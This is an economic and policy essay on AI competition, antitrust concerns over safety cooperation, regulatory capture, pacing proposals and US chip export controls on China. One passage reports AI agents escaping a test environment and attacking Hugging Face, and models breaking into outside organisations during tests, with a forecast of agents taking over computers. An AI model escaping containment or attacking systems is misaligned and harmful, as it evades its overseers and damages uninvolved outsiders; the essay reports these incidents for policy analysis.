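According to a ProMarket analysis cited in AI Central's newsletter article *The "Safety" Cartel*, the arrangement might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The analysis also said that AI companies had previously exaggerated security risks to justify restricting their models. A court would ask whether the arrangement stayed reasonably close to its stated purpose and whether the companies had designed it to benefit themselves. Anthropic could lose even if its concern about security was sincere.

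The antitrust argument would be stronger if the members had agreed to keep competitors out. An American company can usually choose its customers, and Anthropic could have chosen the members without consulting them. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing security requirements and admitting any company that met them, although each new member would make a leak more likely. AI Central adds that companies have had little official guidance on working with competitors since December 2024, when the American antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines. The agencies took comments on new guidelines until May 2026 but had not issued any when the article appeared.

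Restricted access also gives a developer more control over the customers it admits. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic can remove a customer from a restricted-access programme with only the notice, if any, that the programme's terms require. It can also designate models for which it may keep and review everything a customer sends and receives. This helps to catch misuse, but a company developing a competing product may not want Anthropic to see its work.

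### Using a model without selling it

A developer that withholds a model can still use it to write code, run experiments and help build the next one. Suppose two developers each take 12 months to produce a new generation of models, and one of them then builds a model that would cut this to 8 months for anyone who had it. If that developer keeps the model to itself, it will produce three generations in the next two years while its rival produces two. If it sells the model, both will produce three.

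Withholding a model from sale makes sense only if the larger lead over rivals is worth more to the developer than the lost sales. A developer could also gain this lead unintentionally, by withholding a model for security reasons while its own researchers continue to use it. Outsiders might not know the model exists.

Britain once sold cloth abroad while banning the export of the machines that made it, but the ban was widely evaded. An AI developer can similarly sell access to a model without releasing its weights. It has a better chance of keeping them from rivals because they never need to leave its own computers, but its researchers can still take what they know to a competitor.

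Withholding a model may give its developer less of an advantage than the example suggests. Researchers with better ideas still have to wait for chips to test them, and running a withheld model uses chips that could otherwise serve paying customers. A rival may also build a similar model a few months later.

### Which restrictions can rivals avoid?

A company that loses one supplier can usually switch to another. Switching hurts more when the company's customers care about a particular model, so it probably hurt Windsurf more, because its users prized Claude for coding. Switching helps much less if the company wants to train a competing model, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid using their models' outputs for that. The company can instead legally use the outputs of an open-weight model like R1, without the risk of being cut off.

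The bans on training probably restrain large American companies the most, since they have reputations to protect and assets to lose in a lawsuit. The bans restrain foreign companies with no American business less. This may put law-abiding American start-ups at a disadvantage to the Chinese firms that the developers imposing the bans say they are worried about.

If a developer withholds a model that is better than anything on the market, rivals can't fully replace it by turning to another supplier or an open-weight model. The best open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones, so a rival that relies on them starts with a weaker model. It also needs chips to train and run whatever it builds.

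## When do AI safety rules protect the public, and when do they protect incumbents?

A safety rule protects the public when it makes developers reduce a risk they would otherwise impose on others. It protects incumbents when it costs their challengers more than it costs them and doesn't reduce the risk enough to justify the difference. The same rule can do both. In 2026 leading AI developers repeatedly asked for binding rules, and critics accused them of seeking regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it governs.

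### Why a firm might ask for regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Suppose a rule costs each of ten million customers $3 a year and brings each of five firms $5 million a year. The customers lose $30 million in total and the firms gain only $25 million. The rule can still pass, because each firm gains enough to pay for a lobbyist, while no customer will spend an afternoon fighting over $3.

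Stigler thought any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. He pointed out that the board regulating American airlines had not allowed any new major airline since it was created in 1938. He also studied the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier lorries where many farms used them, and where railways carried goods too far for lorries to compete. They also tended to do so where the roads were better. Heavy lorries damage weak roads, so a rule can have a sound purpose even if lobbying affects how strict it is.

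Industries don't always get the rules they want. Congress ended the controls on new airlines in 1978, although most of the big airlines wanted to keep them.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how a self-interested firm can benefit from someone else's sincere campaign. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers gained from a ban because legal shops closed and their customers turned to bootleggers. A politician could help the bootleggers while quoting the Baptists. The bootleggers' profits don't show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. Similarly, a safety rule that benefits an AI developer may still protect the public.

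In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), Luigi Zingales describes a loop in which firms use market power to gain political power, then use that political power to protect their market power. A monopolist has more profit to lose from a new law than a firm in a competitive market does, and more money to spend on politics. Anthropic gave critics a reason to worry about this loop in June 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would give "substantial financial backing" to its own legislative proposals.

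### Political connections among Italian firms

*Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023) tests part of this theory with Italian data from 1993 to 2014. Local politicians in Italy can keep their ordinary jobs, so Akcigit and colleagues matched a register of politicians with social security records to see which firms employed them. They added company accounts, patents and election results. Fewer than 5 per cent of firms had a politician on the payroll in an average year, but those firms employed about a third of workers. Among firms with more than 100 employees, about 45 per cent employed a politician.

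Market leaders were more likely than their competitors to employ politicians and less likely to innovate. Industries with more politically connected firms also had fewer new entrants. These patterns don't prove that the connections kept new competitors out, since large, old firms might hire more politicians and innovate less for other reasons.

To separate cause from effect, Akcigit and colleagues compared firms connected to politicians whose party narrowly won a local election with firms connected to politicians whose party narrowly lost. Chance largely decides very close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. The firms connected to winners then grew faster in employment and revenue but not in productivity.

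This is good evidence that political connections help firms grow without making them more efficient. Some of the help may be harmless, such as getting a permit through a slow office. The study also concerns local politics, where no one was writing safety rules for a new technology, so it can't show how much AI developers would gain from influencing Congress.

### The dispute over slowing AI development

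On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly. It proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer with nearly the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Developers in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

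Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman also promised to admit evaluators. President Trump refused to slow down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, and suggests Stigler's theory as an answer. According to that theory, industry leaders ask for regulation that they expect to survive but their rivals may not.

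Miller (2026) explains in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei asked for a waiver that would let them discuss joint limits on the pace of development. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, he wanted a narrow waiver, but lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies doubted that it would be harmless.

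An agreement between AI developers to release models more slowly looks much the same whether its purpose is safety or profit. Suppose two developers each spend $2 billion on a new model every six months, mainly to avoid losing customers to the other. If they agree to release one model a year, each saves $2 billion a year and neither loses customers. They could spend the savings on safety research or keep them as profit. Either way, subscribers pay the same price for an older model.

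Subscribers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, over this kind of harm, alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 21 September 2026). No court seems to have ruled on the suit by early December. The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and public support for the same essay is weak evidence of one. Amodei's request for a waiver suggests that the companies had not yet made a deal. American law also lets competitors lobby jointly for regulation that hurts their rivals, a principle the Supreme Court applied in *Pennington*, a case over industry-wide wages. Antitrust law therefore offers little protection against regulatory capture itself.

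### Does safety cooperation need an antitrust exemption?

Officials mostly thought safety work did not need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq. Stanley Woodward, by then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, agreed that genuine safety work needs no exemption.

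Their view is convincing when developers share technical information. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies said companies could generally exchange details of cyberattacks, provided they didn't discuss prices, output or business plans. On the same principle, a developer that discovers a way to trick AI models into giving bomb-making instructions could warn its competitors. But a joint decision to delay the next model directly concerns output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a restraint on output or innovation, and that existing law on joint research gives only partial protection.

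Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, although many wanted official guidance. One mentioned the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, claiming that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Members of a pact to slow AI would have to make a similar argument, so they could lose in court even if they were right about the risk.

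Uncertainty about the law can also stop useful cooperation. Lawfare, a website on national security law, argues that cautious companies may avoid working together just because they fear an investigation. Legal guidance would solve much of this problem for companies that want to share information. For a slowdown, a law that binds every developer would be safer than a waiver, because the companies wouldn't have to negotiate in private.

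An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that Ferguson's commission is separately investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. That inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, so it is not evidence of collusion or the exclusion of rivals.

### The case for making every developer slow down

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to spend three more months testing a model. The delay would cost each developer $0.5 billion in sales, and a developer that delayed alone would lose another $3 billion to its rival. Testing would cut the chance of an accident from 5 to 2 per cent. An accident would do $100 billion of damage. The developer would pay $20 billion of that, and outsiders would bear the rest.

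Testing saves each developer an average of $0.6 billion, and if both test, each ends up $0.1 billion better off overall. But neither will test alone, because the other could take its customers and leave it with a $3.5 billion loss. A law that makes both test therefore benefits them both, and it saves outsiders $4.8 billion. In this example, a developer that asks for regulation wants to test without losing customers to the other, not to exclude competitors.

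Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as facing this dilemma. Fortune (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has also said it expects it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

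AI systems have already attacked organisations outside the companies that developed them. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the website Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. Customers can stop buying from a careless developer, but this doesn't protect outsiders, who can be attacked without ever having been customers.

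Amodei says the Hugging Face attack did minimal economic damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) rightly objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards for the test. But even if such an attack had only a 1 per cent chance of happening and would do $300 billion of damage, preventing it would be worth $3 billion. A developer that would bear only a small part of that damage would spend too little on prevention.

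A developer can still slow down alone despite competition. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and mentions recent delays at OpenAI. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up about half of its lead. Its willingness to delay makes the safety motive more believable, but also shows that a developer can take some precautions without a law.

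### How safety rules could keep newcomers out

Many compliance costs don't shrink much for a smaller company. If a safety report costs $10 million, that is 0.1 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion and half for one that earns $20 million. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. A start-up earning $50 million a year could not pay $200 million a year for evaluators, though it would presumably need fewer.

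Waiting for approval also hurts start-ups more than large developers. A large developer can support itself by selling its existing models, while a start-up with nine months of cash might not survive a six-month queue. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, compared one proposal for testing before release to America's driving-licence offices, which are known for their queues. He had accused Anthropic in 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

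Incumbents can also influence what the standards require. They employ most of the relevant experts, and they know which tests their own models will pass. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. He quotes one critic, Nathan Calvin, who objected that those rules seemed to make it very hard for the government to block a developer's systems.

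The evaluators' independence also matters, because a biased evaluator could be lenient with one company and strict with its competitors. The American Conservative points out that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. These ties are a good reason to let a public body choose the evaluators, though they don't show that METR's findings were wrong.

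Open-weight models raise the hardest conflict between safety and competition. They let a start-up build a product without paying OpenAI or Anthropic, and they limit what closed developers can charge. But their developers can't monitor how people use them or take them back if they prove dangerous. A rule requiring every developer to be able to do both would effectively ban open weights. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can guarantee permission to publish every open model and still deal with catastrophic risks. That seems right for the most dangerous models, but it doesn't justify restricting weaker ones whose abilities are already widely available.

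### Amodei's proposal of 30 November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out "an early outline" of legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. He rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

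InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes a proposal by Anthropic's head for mandatory tests, carried out by government agencies or organisations they license. The government could block a developer from training or using a model if its abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

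The waiting period would mostly slow the leaders. In the earlier example, a developer's unreleased model cuts the time it needs for a new generation from 12 months to 8. If the developer has to work without that model for the first three months, it completes a quarter of the job in that time and the rest in six months, for a total of nine months instead of eight. A start-up with no such model loses no time. This fits Amodei's earlier reply to the charge of capture, reported in Fortune (2026), that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies".

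He also wants federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed, and he would keep developers liable for harm even if they followed the rules. An incumbent writing a law purely for its own protection would probably ask for immunity instead. However, letting states go further can lead to differing rules that favour companies with large legal departments over new entrants.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected that the proposal would let developers with many lawyers write the rules and then shut out competitors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) predicted that the evaluators would be Anthropic's associates. Representative Greg Casar instead thought the plan was too weak and called for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO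 Calls for AI Slowdown*.

Mowshowitz supported much of the plan but doubted that the tests and reports would constrain developers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he noted that Anthropic had written one safety framework to comply with California law and kept a separate one for itself. A law that developers can satisfy with paperwork may burden new entrants without making anyone safer.

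The power to block a model could also serve whoever controls the government. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed in June that the United States had shown it was willing to stop a model from spreading, but had not settled who should make that decision or what evidence it should require. An official with that much discretion could approve an ally's model and delay a critic's. Published criteria and a right to appeal would reduce this danger, though they would slow the response to an emergency.

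### Testing a rule for incumbent protection

It is more useful to ask whom a rule exempts, who can change its threshold, who bears its costs and whether it restrains incumbents than to ask whether a developer is sincere. The answers below are rough, particularly for the two proposals that Congress has not enacted.

| Measure | Whom does it exempt? | Who sets the threshold? | Where do the costs fall? | Does it restrain incumbents? |
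|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with less revenue | The state legislature | On large developers | Yes |
| White House Accord | Anyone who doesn't sign | It has none | On companies that keep their promises | Only if they choose |
| Amodei's November proposal | Developers of less advanced models | Congress, perhaps with an agency | Mostly on leaders, if the threshold is high | Yes, including inside their own offices |
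| Antitrust waiver | Not applicable | Whoever grants it | Possibly on customers and developers outside the talks | No, it frees them from a restraint |

The waiver is the worst option because it would let incumbents do something the law now forbids without requiring them to make anything safer. Ferguson's remark about moats is therefore a much stronger objection to a waiver than to mandatory tests.

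Illinois's Senate Bill 315, a frontier AI safety measure, applies only to developers above a revenue threshold. This spares most start-ups the fixed costs of compliance and should still cover the largest developers, so the measure looks unlikely to protect incumbents. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A new company with billions from investors and no sales could train a very capable model and remain exempt. The measure would also cover a developer with high sales and a harmless model.

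A threshold can also discourage growth. Suppose it is $500 million in annual revenue, the figure California uses for the heaviest duties in its law SB 53, and compliance costs $20 million a year. A company that keeps 10 per cent of its revenue as profit earns $49 million on sales of $490 million. Once it crosses the threshold, it needs sales of $690 million to earn as much. It might sell itself to an incumbent rather than try to grow that much. Phasing in the duties would reduce this problem.

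A compute threshold would track risk more closely than a revenue threshold. Anthropic's June proposal would require tests only for models above a certain amount of compute, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO Amodei seeks tougher AI rules*. This approach would cover well-funded newcomers that a revenue threshold misses, but it would also impose costs on the entrants most likely to challenge the leaders, and it could miss a small model that had gained dangerous abilities through distillation. A law could require cheap basic tests of any developer that crosses the compute threshold, and expensive audits only if those tests find a serious risk, so that costs rise with the danger rather than the size of the company.

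It also matters who can change the threshold later. Mowshowitz describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose full licensing scheme covers only companies with very large revenue and AI spending. Some opponents still fear that a regulator could lower the thresholds and restrict open-weight models. Requiring a vote in Congress to lower them would protect entrants better, but Congress may act too slowly if smaller models become dangerous.

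The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does little to hinder new competitors or protect the public. Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. It has no legal force, so start-ups and signatories alike can ignore it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company abandoning its promises could endanger the public, InfoCom reports. The accord would begin to exclude newcomers if federal agencies bought AI only from signatories, because a start-up would then have to pay for an auditor before it could sell to them.

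## Can one state hold back another's progress in AI?

Since 2022 the United States has tried to limit China's supply of the chips used to train and run AI models. The policy has probably slowed Chinese developers, but it has not stopped them from building capable models. Chips are easier to control than anything else that goes into AI. A model's weights fit on a few hard drives and researchers can carry ideas in their heads, but a large training run needs thousands of chips that only a few companies can make.

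### How the American controls work

An American company that wants to sell an advanced AI chip to China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. Foreign companies often need one too, because the "foreign direct product rule" extends American export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses some. A Taiwanese company can therefore break American law by selling a Taiwanese chip to a Chinese customer without a licence.

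The first rules, in October 2022, limited both China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them, because BIS considered such chips critical for military advantage. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for China, such as the H800, and BIS restricted those in 2023. In December 2024, BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment, and applied its rules to more goods made outside the United States, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for chip factories and packaging firms, after TSMC made chips that ended up in processors sold by Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer.

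American law alone can't easily stop a Dutch company from selling its machines, so the United States also presses its allies to adopt their own controls. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) says that since 2019 the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling China its best chip-printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. In 2023 the government extended the restriction to the best of the older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light.

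The main rules in early December 2026 were as follows.

| What a Chinese company wants | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's newest chips (Blackwell and Rubin) | BIS presumes it will refuse a licence |
| Nvidia's H200, for use in China | BIS decides case by case, with conditions |
| Large-scale use of advanced chips in a data centre abroad | The supplier or data centre needs a licence |
| ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines | The Dutch government blocks sales |
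| ASML's older DUV machines | The Dutch government restricts only the best of them |

Congress may tighten these rules. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, though none was yet law. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip licences, the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to report their location, and the MATCH Act would give allies eight months to restrict most of the remaining DUV machines.

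### Why Nvidia may sell China the H200

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse to let China buy the H200 and similar chips. To qualify, a chip must have a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

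Nvidia must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders. The total number of H200s it ships to China may not exceed half the number it has shipped to customers in the United States. An American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. H200s made in Taiwan therefore pass through the United States on their way to China, and the US government collects a 25 per cent import duty on them. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes it will refuse exports to China from anywhere other than the United States.

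Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026). In other words, Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them instead of for Huawei's.

### Closing the rental route

Until recently, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could rent them abroad, apparently legally. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers.

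A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). That equals about 750 Nvidia H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns, if it starts using them for such customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

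This rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also asked Congress for a law on remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had the power to regulate it. BIS now claims that such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

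The threshold applies to one data centre or several linked ones. A Chinese company might therefore still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres. That would help it answer customers' questions, since any of the ten could handle a question alone. It would help much less with training a large model, which normally requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly over fast connections.

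### How many chips has China obtained?

Legal sales of the H200 to China have been smaller than the United States allowed. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing wants them to use Chinese chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, says the first deliveries arrived in August. Each buyer's allowance is thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites Reuters reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 waited in Hong Kong for Beijing to let them in.

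The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, they would cost $15 billion. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this total included other chips in the same family. Either the estimate is too high or Nvidia recorded many of the sales at another time. In November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why.

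Smugglers also took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, according to a 2025 estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, though they thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of its chips had reached China illicitly, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China.

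China's own factories can't yet make up the difference. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and output has probably grown since, but chipmaking equipment still limits it. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's AI processors with DUV machines. Industry insiders cited by Hindustan Times estimate that about 40 per cent of the chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80 per cent at factories with better machines, so each working chip costs about twice as much to make.

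The controls took years to negotiate, which also gave Chinese factories time to stock up on machines before they could lose access to them. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, and by one estimate China now has at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

### Training, serving users and model quality

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. These complaints are fairly good evidence of a shortage, because a company lobbying against export controls would do better to claim that they had no effect. Developers may still exaggerate their difficulties to win government support or make their achievements look greater.

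The shortage has not prevented Chinese companies from training good models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls. Its engineers found ways around the H800's slow connections between chips. DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers can use them too, on more and better chips. This weakens the argument, sometimes drawn from DeepSeek's success, that controls backfire by making Chinese developers more efficient.

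Nvidia's chips seem harder to replace for training models than for serving users. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training, while using Huawei's to serve users. Huawei has trained large models on its own chips, so it can be done, but a developer loses time if its training runs keep failing.

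Serving users also takes chips away from research. Suppose an American developer has 400,000 chips and a Chinese one has 100,000, and each needs 60,000 to serve its customers. The American developer has 340,000 left for research and training, and the Chinese developer has 40,000. The American developer has four times as many chips in total, but 8.5 times as many for building its next model. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting customers' demands used up most of his team's computing capacity, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

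The effect on model quality is harder to measure. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to training with less computing power than the leading closed models. Distillation and published research probably offset part of this disadvantage. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if their developers could buy any chip they liked, and American companies would probably have more chips even without the controls, because they spend far more on data centres.

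The evidence therefore suggests that one state can delay another's progress in AI but not prevent it. The evidence of delay is strongest for chip supply and the capacity to serve users, and weaker for the quality of the best models. A delay could still matter a great deal, as it did in Soviet computing.

### How controls encourage substitutes

Britain's ban on exporting machinery helped create a competitor in Belgium. Controls on chip exports to China could similarly strengthen Huawei. Suppose Chinese companies would otherwise spend $20 billion a year on Nvidia's chips, and the controls shift half of that to Huawei. If Huawei spends a fifth of its revenue on research, it has another $2 billion a year to improve its chips. Nvidia has less to spend, and more engineers learn to write software for Huawei's chips.

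Chinese makers of chip-making tools have grown as well. The broker Bernstein estimates that their share of sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. The MATCH Act would probably speed this up, and would take away revenue that helps ASML and American and Japanese toolmakers stay ahead. It would also hurt customers elsewhere, because China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, an older type used in cars and household electronics.

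The controls are only partly responsible, though. China's government was already trying to replace foreign chips before 2022. When the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing kept most of them out, so Huawei still had a protected home market. Beijing might have let more in if the United States had not shown that it could cut off supplies, but it is unlikely to become dependent on Nvidia again just because Washington relaxes the controls.

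Huawei needs better chip-making machines and more high-bandwidth memory, but even with enough money it can't immediately buy them, because the United States and its allies restrict both. If they restricted only chips, Huawei would gain customers and could expand to serve them. Restricting the machines makes that expansion harder, at least until Chinese toolmakers catch up, so the equipment restrictions matter more for a lasting delay than the chip restrictions.

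### Chinese retaliation

China can retaliate by withholding minerals whose supply it dominates, such as gallium and rare earths. Rare earths are used in magnets, motors and weapons as well as chip-making equipment.

The threat has already changed American policy. In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even small amounts of its rare earths. Within weeks the two countries agreed a truce in which China suspended this requirement and the United States suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In November 2026 rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier level, though the only source for this is a reposted news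 report, Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026).

China has other ways to respond. In August 2026 it tightened export controls on drones and their parts and put six American organisations on a countermeasures list, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that, after the rule on rented chips, China's commerce ministry threatened further measures if the United States persisted.

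Retaliation has the same weakness as chip controls. If China cuts off gallium, other countries have a reason to build their own refineries, and China loses both its customers and its power to threaten them. Each side therefore does best by threatening to cut off supplies but rarely following through.

### Should the United States try to widen its lead?

Supporters of the controls worry first about war. An army with better AI might find targets faster, break into more enemy computers or design better weapons. Because chips have so many uses, a seller can't easily keep a civilian customer's chips from helping the military. Scissors and Wong (2026) argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington can't credibly claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

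Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives safety as a second reason. He has called on developers to slow down, but he also wants the United States to widen its lead over China. If American developers are three months ahead, they can spend at most three months on extra testing before they lose their lead, whereas with a year's lead they could spend six months and still be first.

A longer lead over China improves safety only if American developers use the extra time for safety work, and they are also racing one another. The safety argument for chip controls therefore depends on an American law or agreement that slows them all down.

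Critics object that the controls are a bid for hegemony. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* reports that China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". China also uses its own exports to coerce other countries, so it is not a neutral judge, but other countries have reason to complain. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States and the seller reports the transaction. A Malaysian cloud company must wait for permission to buy chips that Amazon could install in the same town without a licence. BIS made the exception because it worries about chips being diverted to China, but the exception also protects American cloud companies from local competitors.

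The controls may reduce American influence as well. The United States can threaten to withhold chips from Chinese developers who depend on them, but that threat will no longer work once those developers have switched to Huawei. The controls may also convince China's leaders that the United States wants to keep their country permanently behind, which would give them a stronger reason to race.

Chinese state media replied to Amodei that a global framework without China is not global. They have a point, because if American developers slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the Americans would eventually lose the lead that let them slow down. But China is unlikely to accept limits that keep it in second place, just as the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for controlling the atomic bomb.

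### Could threats of sabotage prevent a bid for dominance?

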